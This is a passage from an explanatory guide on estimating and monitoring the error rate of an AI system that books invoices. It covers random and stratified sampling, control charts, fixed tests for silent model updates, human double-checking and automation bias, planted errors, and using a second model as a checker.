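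The estimate is valid even if the groups predict errors poorly, because entries are drawn at random within each group and the results are weighted afterwards. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains this for groups based on a model's own stated confidence. A bad guess about which entries are risky only makes the estimate less precise.

### Why suspicious cases can't give the overall rate

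Many teams look mainly at outputs that seem odd. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (hamel.dev, 2025), a guide by practitioners, recommends reviewing at least 100 fresh records every two to four weeks. In between, it suggests reviewing 10 to 20 a week, focusing on outliers such as very long conversations. Reviewing outliers is a sensible way to discover new kinds of error, but it can't give even an approximate error rate.

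The clerk can't estimate the system's error rate by checking only the entries that look wrong. Suppose she picks the 100 strangest-looking of the month's 10,000 entries and finds that 40 are wrong. The 40% error rate among those entries doesn't apply to the whole month, because she chose them for looking wrong. Dividing the 40 errors by all 10,000 entries gives 0.4%, but that assumes the other 9,900 are all correct. Weighting can't fix the estimate either. In the stratified sample, each large invoice had a one in five chance of selection, so it counted as five invoices. Ordinary-looking entries had no chance of selection here, so no weighting of the entries she checked can account for them.

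Choosing hard cases can also give a misleading estimate of how well a check works. Crayton asked six language models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, using six kinds of prompt. An automatic scorer marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. Crayton tested the scorer by measuring its precision, the share of flagged responses that a second rater also considered wrong.

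Two audits of the same scorer sampled responses differently. One covered 550 responses and deliberately included many difficult ones. The other covered 288, with equal numbers from every model and every kind of prompt. For the prompt that neutrally asked the model to reconsider, the scorer's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 0.667 in the hard audit and 0.958 in the representative one. Someone who had seen only the hard audit would have concluded that a third of the scorer's flags were wrong, when the figure for ordinary cases was closer to one in 24.

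The exact numbers are uncertain. The 0.958 comes from just 23 correct flags out of 24, and the two ranges overlap slightly (0.454 to 0.828 and 0.798 to 0.993). The raters were also AI models whose accuracy is unknown. But precision was higher in the representative audit for all six kinds of prompt, partly because precision depends on how common errors are among the cases examined, as well as on how good the scorer is.

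Crayton recommends using a random or balanced sample to measure the error rate and a separate set of hard cases to find failures. The invoice company could check its 400 random entries and also let the clerk investigate whatever looks odd, as long as it keeps the two counts separate.

### Has the error rate changed?

To see whether the system is getting worse, which a single month's sample can't show, the company can check a smaller sample every week and plot the number of errors on a control chart, a graph with a limit that ordinary variation should rarely cross. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s.

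Suppose the company checks 200 entries a week and the usual error rate is 2%. It should find an average of 4 errors a week, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2. The limit is usually set three standard deviations above the average, which is 9.94 here, so the chart signals at 10 or more errors. If the error rate is still 2%, this happens in less than 1% of weeks.

However, the chart is not very sensitive. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the company should expect 8 errors in each weekly sample, which is still below the limit. The chart will signal in only about 28% of weeks, so detecting the change takes three and a half weeks on average. By then, the system has made about 160 more errors than usual. There is a 27% chance that the chart won't signal in the first four weeks.

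A lower limit catches the change sooner, but it also gives more false signals:

| Signal at | False signals if the rate is still 2% | Chance of a signal each week if the rate is 4% | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | One every 20 weeks | 55% | 1.8 weeks |
| 9 errors | One every 50 weeks | 41% | 2.5 weeks |
| 10 errors | One every 134 weeks | 28% | 3.6 weeks |

If looking into a false signal takes an afternoon, the company can probably tolerate two or three a year, so 8 may be a better limit than the customary 10.

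A common alternative is to calculate a new confidence interval each week and raise an alarm whenever it crosses a threshold. glide-py's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, the manual for a monitoring tool, warns against this because every check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each weekly check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. The control chart has the same problem, but its limit makes the weekly chance much smaller and lets the company choose how many false alarms it will accept.

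The chart also needs a reliable estimate of the usual error rate. Eight errors in 400 entries could come from a usual rate as low as 1% or as high as nearly 4%, and a limit based on the wrong rate would signal far too often or hardly ever. Ten weeks of checks without unusual problems, or 2,000 entries, would give a better estimate. If the usual rate is 0.2%, a weekly sample of 200 would contain no errors in most weeks, and the chart would be close to useless.

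### A fixed test for silent updates

The error rate might change if the AI provider alters the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent updates" for changes that affect a system's behaviour without public disclosure. Companies often request a model from a provider by a general name, and the provider decides which version answers. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of its model.

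Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents of nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered some kind of versioned name, but only five documented a name that stays tied to one fixed version, and only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. Using a fixed version where one exists removes some of the risk, but the provider can still change the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the way it directs requests between models. These changes might not appear in the "model and version" field of the company's log.

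It is hard to say how common this is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly measurements of 189 services from ten providers for over four months. The measurements compared the probabilities that each model assigned to its next word or part of a word, and the researchers concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. But they had no independent record of when changes happened, and a shift in probabilities doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's computer code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. A change in formatting alone could cause such a fall, but it would still break a program that relied on the old format.

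A weekly sample might take a month to reveal such a change, but a fixed test can be much quicker. The company sets aside, say, 300 old invoices with agreed reference answers and runs them through the live system every night or every week. Software compares the results with these answers, so nobody has to mark anything after the first time.

Using the same invoices each time prevents chance differences between samples from affecting the result, and the company can see exactly which entries changed. Suppose the system got 294 of the 300 right last week and 290 this week. Those totals are too close to mean much, but comparing the individual entries shows that 2 went from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. If five of those six are credit notes, the company can quickly see where the problem lies.

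*RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing AI systems safely, suggests a similar measure for systems that choose between actions such as answering, declining and passing a request to a person. The measure is the share of test requests for which two versions of the system choose different actions. The new action may be better, so the measure only identifies which requests to inspect. It also misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because the action is "answer" both times, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

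Models can give different answers to the same input even when nothing has changed. The company should run the test several times during a quiet period to learn how many entries usually change, and investigate only when clearly more of them do. Barking Iguana's *Catching a Regression After the Deploy, Not From the Complaints*, a blog post for developers, gives the same advice for written answers, whose wording constantly varies.

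The post also explains why the test should run on a schedule, not only when the company installs something new. In its invented example, a freight company's customer assistant starts giving vague answers on a Wednesday, although nobody has released any software that day. A nightly job has reloaded some reorganised documents, and the model's name has begun to point to a newer version. Speed, cost and error messages all look normal, and the company finds out on Friday from a support team leader. The invoice company could have the same problem after somebody reorganises the supplier register.

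A fixed test can't replace the weekly sample. The 300 old invoices include none from suppliers who joined last month. And if staff keep adjusting the prompt until those 300 come out right, the score will overstate how much the system has improved on other invoices. *RADE* recommends testing every update on fresh cases as well as the fixed set.

Comparing the fixed test with the weekly sample can help locate a problem. If results on the fixed test get worse, part of the system has changed, such as the model, the prompt or the records it looks up. If they stay level while the weekly sample gets worse, the invoices have probably changed, perhaps because a large supplier has a new layout. The checkers may also have become stricter, which the company can test by having them re-mark some entries they marked months ago.

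## Having a second person check, and measuring what reviewers catch

Random sampling removes very few errors, so the invoice company still relies on the clerk to catch most of those that pass the rules. If she misses too many, the company can have a second person check as well.

How much a second person helps depends mainly on what they see before they decide. Someone who starts from the same proposed answer as the clerk will tend to miss the same errors.

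### Three ways to check an entry

A reviewer can read and approve the AI system's entry, as the clerk does now. A reviewer can also write down her own answers for the most important fields before the screen shows her the entry. The most thorough method is to redo the entry without seeing the AI system's version, as the company does for its random sample.

| Method | Time per entry | Time for 10,000 entries | Main weakness |
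|---|---|---|---|
| Read and approve | 1 minute | 167 hours | The reviewer starts from the AI system's answer |
| Answer first | 2 minutes | 333 hours | The fields she didn't fill in herself get only a glance |
| Redo blind | 5 minutes | 833 hours | It costs about as much as having no AI system |

These times are assumptions, and a company should measure its own. Redoing entries also creates disagreements that somebody has to settle. Suppose the person who redoes them gets 3% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI system's. The two versions will then differ on about 490 entries, and the AI system will be right on about 290 of those. Settling all 490 at five minutes each takes another 41 hours. The company finds about 194 of the 200 errors this way.

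Few companies would pay someone to redo every invoice by hand, since they bought the system to avoid that typing. Redoing only the 1,000 invoices over €5,000 would take 83 hours, which is easier to justify.

### What happened when hospitals required two nurses

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

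The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But 92.5% of those doses got a "primed" check, in which one nurse shares information that might influence the other, such as "that's 5 ml, isn't it?" Only 36 doses (1.0%) got an independent check.

The required checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a second check, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

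For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional. Nurses did one for 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower with those doses (5% to 46%). Nurses who choose to ask for a second opinion may pay more attention to it. They may also be more careful in general, which would lower their error rate with or without the check.

Other studies don't settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, agreed that good studies were lacking, but still defends using independent checks selectively in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade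 Providers From Using Them*. The two positions are compatible because only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

Even a check that works can take a lot of time. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which double-checking was associated with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications, against 2.98 with a single check. In the children's hospital, each second check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Combining these figures gives roughly 120 hours of checking for each error prevented. The invoice company has about 20 wrong entries per 1,000, so a second checker there has much more to find, although a wrong cost centre does less harm than a wrong dose.

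Two signatures on a form don't show whether the second person checked independently or was influenced by the first person's answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that studies often count a recorded second check as proof that nurses followed the rule, without examining how they did it. Software can make an invoice check independent by hiding the first person's decision until the second has submitted theirs. But if both people see the AI system's entry, that entry still influences them both.

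### What independence is worth

Suppose two checkers each catch 70% of wrong entries when working alone. The first misses 30%, so the share that both miss is 30% multiplied by the fraction of those missed entries that the second also misses.

| | Misses unrelated | Misses overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries | 200 | 200 |
| Caught by the first checker | 140 | 140 |
| Share of the remaining 60 that the second catches | 70% | 30% |
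| Extra errors caught | 42 | 18 |
| Escaped | 18 (9%) | 42 (21%) |

In both columns, the second checker catches 140 of the 200 errors, but where misses overlap, the first checker has already caught 122 of those. Testing each person separately would give 70% for both and would not show how much their misses overlap. At a minute per entry, the second check takes 167 hours, which is about four hours for each extra error caught if misses are unrelated and nine if they overlap.

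One reason for overlap is that people put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports experiments in which participants had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and didn't expect to be assessed individually found 25% fewer failures than those working alone. As a result, the two partners together did no better than one person.

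Reduced effort may not explain all of that. If two people each find a quarter fewer failures than someone working alone, and their misses are unrelated, together they should still find more than the person working alone, as long as that person finds less than about 89% of failures. Unless people working alone already found that many, the partners must have missed many of the same failures.

When participants expected individual feedback, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pair together did better than one person. In an earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, people also cross-checked less when they believed a crewmate was monitoring too, and feedback again reduced the effect. The invoice company should therefore record what each reviewer catches, not just what the team catches.

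People may also put in less effort when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked found fewer defects than people working alone. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the researchers expect a greater loss of motivation in long shifts of routine work with little monitoring or feedback, conditions much like the clerk's.

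Two checkers can miss the same errors even if both work hard and never confer, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 120 of the 200 wrong entries are easy, and each checker catches 95% of them. The other 80 break accounting rules that neither checker knows well, and each catches 32.5% of those. Each checker still catches 70% overall, but both miss about 37 of the same errors (18%), roughly twice as many as the simple calculation predicts. Nearly all of these are hard errors.

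Choosing checkers who know different things might reduce this kind of overlap, but hiding one checker's decision from the other doesn't. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff looked for planted hazards in a simulated drug administration. Nurses and healthcare assistants checked expiry dates more diligently, while physicians were more likely to notice a documented allergy. Instead of using two clerks, the invoice company could pair one with someone from the warehouse who knows which building the cleaners cleaned.

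### Warnings and traffic lights

A warning that the AI system makes mistakes takes almost no effort to give. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. They had to decide whether each sample had more dark or light cells, which most found easy. A simulated AI system labelled 60 samples and was always wrong about the ten with one particular mixture of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the system.

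In the first experiment, 175 students used the system. Those who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the samples on which it erred, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct and 29% for those who had read neither. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, so it is not good evidence for stating the error rate instead of the accuracy.

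The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Participants who saw it misjudged about 17% of the samples on which the system erred, compared with about 30% of those who didn't. The third experiment repeated the same warning with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI system's help:

| Group | Misjudged where the AI system was wrong | Misjudged the same kind of sample after it was switched off |
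|---|---|---|
| AI system, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI system, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI system | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made almost no difference while the system was running. Vicente and Matute say it still helped afterwards, because the warned group no longer did significantly worse than the people who had worked without AI throughout. The evidence for that benefit is weak, though, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

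Reviewers can know roughly how often an AI system is wrong without knowing which of its answers to doubt. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI system said they had detected errors in its recommendations, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They still accepted about a third of its wrong answers, though they could presumably have got nearly all of those right by themselves.

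A cue about the particular case could help with that. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, tested one with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three AI models of different families.

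The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the true gain could be very small. The result is encouraging because in an earlier trial by the same lead researcher, planted errors lowered doctors' scores even after 20 hours of AI training. The group received both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the general figure or the traffic light raised the scores. If it was the traffic light, the result depends on the three models not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes. Half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors, so a clerk who sees one red light among hundreds of green ones might respond differently.

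### Answering before seeing the entry

There is little direct evidence on whether answering first works, but two experiments bear on it.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who worked without AI misjudged only 4% of the samples on which the AI system would have misled them. Across all 60 samples, they made about two mistakes each, compared with nearly four for people who had the system's help. Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI system's output would presumably start out as accurate as the people who worked without it, but the experiment can't show how many would keep a correct answer after seeing the system disagree.

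In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw the answer from GPT-4 (a 2023 model), gave a new estimate, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right.

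Even when GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and their confidence rose again after their research. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Participants ended up 73% to 74% accurate, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. The research was of some use, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

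Everyone in that experiment gave an estimate first, so it can't show whether doing so helped, but it does show that a first answer offers little protection to people who are mostly guessing. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the model alone or people alone. They suggest that participants may have simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. A clerk who does this will catch errors in familiar accounts and approve whatever the AI system proposes for unfamiliar ones.

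The company can reduce the risk that a reviewer changes a correct answer by having the software store what she typed and send any disagreement with the AI system to someone else, instead of asking her to choose between the two answers. The software should ask her only for fields she knows how to fill in. For a new kind of purchase, the person who ordered the goods is probably a better reviewer.

A disagreement doesn't always mean that the AI system is wrong. The simulated system was right about another difficult mixture of cells, and people who had its help misjudged 3% to 5% of samples, compared with 13% for people without AI.

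### Planting known errors, step by step

The company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors that it already knows about. Suppose it does this in a month before it has introduced any rule checks:

1. Someone other than the reviewers picks 50 of the month's entries and verifies them against the invoices.
2. They change one field in each, copying the kinds of error that the AI system really makes.
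3. They record each payment number, the right value and the changed one in a list that the reviewers can't see.
4. They scatter the 50 altered entries through the month's queue.
5. The payment software blocks every entry on the list, whatever the reviewers decide.
6. At the end, they compare the reviewers' decisions with the list, tell each reviewer the result, and release the correct versions for payment.

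The block in step 5 is essential, and the company should test it before planting any errors. If it fails, the planted errors will lead to wrong payments. The company should also remove the planted errors that reviewers catch, because otherwise somebody may phone a supplier about a mistake that isn't on the invoice. The log should mark all 50 planted errors so that nobody later counts them as the AI system's.

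If the reviewers catch 30 of the 50, their detection rate is 60%. Wilson's formula, which the company already uses for its random samples, gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. The estimated number of real errors is:

real errors = real errors found ÷ detection rate

If the same reviewers found 120 real errors that month, there were about 120 ÷ 0.60 = 200 in total, and the reviewers missed about 80. The two ends of the interval give a range of roughly 166 to 260 real errors. That range covers only the uncertainty in the detection rate, so the full uncertainty is a little greater. If the company plants 50 errors a month for four months and the reviewers catch 120 of the 200 planted errors, the interval for the detection rate narrows to about 53% to 67%.

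The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose half of the planted errors were garbled digits and half were wrong accounts, but the real errors included a larger share of wrong accounts:

| Kind of error | Planted | Caught | Detection rate | Real errors found | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled digits | 25 | 22 | 88% | 66 | 75 |
| Wrong accounts | 25 | 8 | 32% | 54 | 169 |
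| Total | 50 | 30 | 60% | 120 | 244 |

Dividing 120 by the overall rate of 60% gives 200, which is 44 too few. Calculating each kind separately corrects for the difference, but rates based on only 25 of each kind are very uncertain.

Errors copied from the clerk's own reports are probably too easy, since she caught the originals. Errors from the random sample are better models because they include some she missed. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants found or avoided a median of six out of eight items, but only 55% noticed the wrong drug and 55% noticed the documented allergy. A company that reported only the overall result could miss a weakness like that.

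Planting too many errors changes the behaviour the company wants to measure. Fifty planted errors would raise the share of wrong entries from 2% to 2.5%, which the clerk would hardly notice. Five hundred would raise it to about 7%, and she might catch more just because errors had become more common.

Airports use a similar method on their baggage screeners. Software inserts false images of weapons and explosives into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. It then reveals that the image was false, so the bag can go through. Screeners also learn when they have missed a threat, which they rarely find out with ordinary bags. The clerk's ordinary work lacks this feedback too, so planted errors might improve her checking as well as measure it.

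Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when or where. The company should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every entry would catch all 50 planted errors.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers' findings

Two reviewers can also provide an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose they separately check the same 2,000 entries. One finds 24 errors and the other finds 20, including 12 that both found. Someone has confirmed that all the errors are real.

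The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 24 errors, or half. If she also found half of all the errors, her 20 must be half of the total, so there were about 40:

24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

Together the reviewers found 32 different errors (24 + 20 − 12), which leaves about 8 that neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 34 to 55.

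The method assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, which is often false. If both tend to miss the same kind of error, the estimate is too low. In the earlier example, with 120 easy errors and 80 hard ones, each reviewer would find 140, of which about 117 would be the same. The formula would give a total of 168 errors, when there were 200. If neither reviewer knows which cost centre pays for cleaning, the estimate leaves out those errors entirely.

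The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on amounts and the other on accounts, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they have found nearly all of them. So the differences in knowledge that help a pair catch errors also make the estimate less reliable. It is most useful as a warning. If two similar reviewers find few errors in common, many errors are probably still undiscovered, but a large overlap isn't proof that few remain.

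### Workload and the authority to reject

If the clerk spends all 160 of her monthly working hours checking entries, she has 58 seconds for each of the 10,000, little more than reviewers in the emissions experiment spent on a single value. At five minutes per entry, she could properly check about 1,900 a month. The company should therefore choose which entries she checks, because otherwise she will have to choose them herself under pressure.

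Nurses have to make similar choices. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and a lack of available colleagues all made nurses less likely to do required second checks. In one study, nurses under time pressure deliberately skipped checks when they thought the risk was low or felt confident in their own and their colleagues' accuracy. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems seemed to make nurses do the checks more often, although few studies had tested them well. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks mainly in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them. At the invoice company, the higher-risk situations might be changes of bank details, payments over €5,000 and invoices from new suppliers.

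A reviewer also needs the authority to reject an output. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. A clerk may similarly hesitate to question a system that the finance director chose. She should be able to stop a payment with one click, without first asking a manager or working out the right answer, and someone else can investigate afterwards. If she has an hourly target for entries, each rejection makes it harder to reach, so time spent on queries shouldn't count against her.

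## Using a second AI model as the checker

The invoice company's clerk has time to properly check only about a fifth of the month's 10,000 entries, but a checking model can compare them all with their invoices quickly and fairly cheaply. Developers call this use of a model "LLM-as-a-judge".

The company can use the checking model's verdicts to choose which entries the clerk should look at, or to estimate the error rate. A mediocre checking model can be quite useful for choosing entries but almost useless for estimating the error rate.

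### Setting up the checking model

For each entry, the company gives the checking model the original invoice, the accounting rules and the proposed entry, and asks whether the entry is correct. It could instead have the checking model fill in the ten fields without seeing the entry, and use ordinary software to compare the two versions. Like having a person redo the entry blind, this method misses a mistake that appears in both versions.

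Narrow questions probably work better than broad ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined cases in which leading models wrongly judged whether work met a written criterion. Some models accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, while others added requirements that weren't in it. "Is the amount the figure beside 'Total due'?" leaves less room for either mistake than "Is this entry right?"

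The checking model can also give a score. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so software can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

A threshold then turns the score into a flag, and the clerk reviews every entry that scores below it. Suppose the invoice company tries three thresholds:

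| Flag scores below | Correct entries flagged | Wrong entries caught | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 (1%) | 60 (30%) | 13 hours |
| 0.5 | 490 (5%) | 120 (60%) | 51 hours |
| 0.8 | 1,960 (20%) | 156 (78%) | 176 hours |

For each extra error caught, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about 38 minutes of review, and moving from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about three and a half hours.

Another way to choose a threshold is to set a limit on false alarms and take the highest threshold that stays within it. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, describes a system called CRC Monitor that does this. Its developers measured the false alarm rate on examples with known answers and added a safety margin because the rate could be higher on new data. With a limit of 20% false alarms, the system caught about 75% to 80% of wrong solutions to maths problems,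 depending on which model wrote them. That limit would be too high for the invoice company, because most of its entries are correct and up to a fifth of those would need review.

### Why accuracy is a misleading measure

With the threshold at 0.5, the checking model accepts 95% of correct entries and 40% of wrong ones:

| | Correct entries | Wrong entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,310 | 80 | 9,390 |
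| Flagged | 490 | 120 | 610 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The checking model classifies 9,430 of the 10,000 entries correctly, or 94.3%. A program that accepted every entry would classify 9,800 correctly, or 98%, but would catch no errors. So a supplier who advertises a checking model as "94% accurate" has said very little about whether it can find errors.

About one in five flagged entries is wrong, compared with one in 50 of all entries. If the clerk redoes the 610 flagged entries, she can find up to 120 errors, whereas 610 entries picked at random would contain about 12. The checking model makes her time roughly ten times as productive, even though about four in five of its flags are false alarms.

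The other 80 errors go undetected unless another check catches them. Of the accepted entries, 0.85% are wrong, so the clerk shouldn't treat acceptance as proof that an entry is correct.

Some checking models are particularly inclined to accept answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of other models' answers, and roughly 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers. The invoice company can't use that share to compare its own checking model with these judges, because the share depends on how common wrong answers are. Only 80 of its model's 570 mistakes are wrong acceptances, but that is because so few of the entries it checks are wrong.

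### Correcting the error rate

Counting flags gives a poor estimate of the error rate. The checking model flags 6.1% of entries, about three times the true error rate of 2%. But if the company knows how often the checking model accepts correct and wrong entries, it can adjust the estimate.

Accepted entries are either correct ones that the checking model rightly accepted or wrong ones that it missed:

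acceptance rate = 0.95 × true accuracy + 0.40 × (1 − true accuracy)

Solving for the true accuracy gives:

true accuracy = (acceptance rate − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40)

The checking model accepted 93.9% of entries, so the true accuracy is (0.939 − 0.40) ÷ 0.55, or 98%. Epidemiologists use this calculation, called the Rogan–Gladen formula, to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect.

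The formula works perfectly here because the example supplies the exact acceptance rates. A real company has to estimate them from entries that people have checked, and a small mistake in the first one does great damage:

| Assumed acceptance rate for correct entries | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 93% | Below zero |
| 94% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 96% | 3.8% |

To measure that rate to within one percentage point, the company would need people to verify about 1,800 correct entries. If it has enough staff to do that, it would do better to have them count the errors in a random sample of the same size.

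The acceptance rate for wrong entries matters less. Assuming 50% instead of 40% changes the estimated error rate only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

### When the correction points the wrong way

The divisor in the formula, 0.55, is Youden's J, which measures how well the checking model separates correct entries from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong entries equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before relying on any corrected estimate, because a low J magnifies errors in the acceptance rates.

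The same checking model can also have a different J for each system it checks. Fiedler tested this with multiple-choice biology questions from MMLU-Pro. When Mistral Large judged answers from two smaller models, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison on these questions, applying the rates measured on one model's answers to both models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

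The invoice company could make the same mistake when it changes its AI system. Suppose the new system gets 3% of entries wrong instead of 2%, but its errors look more plausible. The checking model now accepts 60% of wrong entries and 95.5% of correct ones, so it accepts 94.4% of all entries. If the company still assumes the old acceptance rates of 40% and 95%, the formula gives an error rate of about 1.0%, and the company would wrongly conclude that errors had halved.

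### Does a checking model save human checks?

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares the correction formula with having people check a random sample. Eight models answered up to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the other seven models checked each model's answers, making 56 pairs of answering and checking models. The researchers calculated how many human checks each method would need to reach the same precision.

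The checking model saved human checks in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with images, it saved none. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 checked Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model. A random sample needed 1.45 times as many human checks as that pair did. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but using them took four times as many human checks as a random sample.

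Even these results slightly overstate how much the checking models help. The calculation assumes that the researchers can obtain the ideal mix of correct and wrong answers for measuring the acceptance rates, but in practice somebody has to find the wrong answers first. It also leaves out the cost of running the checking model. With that cost included, each of the six pairs saved money only if a human check cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

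Both tests are multiple-choice, and the models got far more than 2% of the questions wrong, so the counts don't apply directly to invoices. But the formula is less efficient when errors are rare. By the same calculation, the invoice company would need about one and a half times as many human checks with its checking model as with a random sample if 20% of entries were wrong, and roughly eight times as many if 2% were wrong. At 2%, it would have to check about 3,400 entries by hand to match the precision of a random sample of 400.

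Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, reaches a more encouraging result. In one of Kim's examples, a study that would need 200 human reviews can manage with 65 if a model also rates 2,000 outputs. This example is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that the model's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the human ratings. Kim's formula can be written as:

human reviews needed = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N/n* − R²)

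Here N is the number of outputs the model rates, n* is the number of human reviews needed without the model, and R² is the share of variation explained. With N = 2,000, n* = 200 and R² = 0.70, 65 human reviews are needed. More model ratings would reduce that number, but not below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

For the invoice company, R² is only about 10%, because the checking model's verdict is a weak indicator of whether any one entry is correct. Entries it flags are still about 80% likely to be correct, and entries it accepts were very likely to be correct anyway. With that R², Kim's formula gives about 180 human reviews instead of 200, even if the model rates all 10,000 entries. If the company normally checks 400 entries a month, it would save about 40 checks, or just over three hours.

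To explain 70% of the variation at a 2% error rate, the checking model would have to catch about 85% of errors and raise only about 30 false alarms a month. The model in the example catches 60% and raises 490. Kim assumed a very informative model, so Kim's 65 reviews are compatible with the poor results on MMLU-Pro.

### A better way to combine the two

The two papers also combine human and model judgements differently. The correction formula estimates the error rate from the checking model's acceptance rate, without using any direct count of errors. Kim uses the human reviews as the main evidence and the model only to adjust for chance variation in the sample.

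For the invoice company, the adjustment is the same weighting that it uses for a stratified sample. Suppose 30 of its 400 randomly chosen entries are ones that the checking model flagged, and 6 of those are wrong. Another 3 are wrong among the 370 it accepted. The plain estimate is 9 in 400, or 2.25%. But flagged entries make up 7.5% of the sample and only 6.1% of the month, so the sample happens to contain too many risky entries. Weighting the two groups by their true shares gives:

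0.061 × 6/30 + 0.939 × 3/370 = 2.0%

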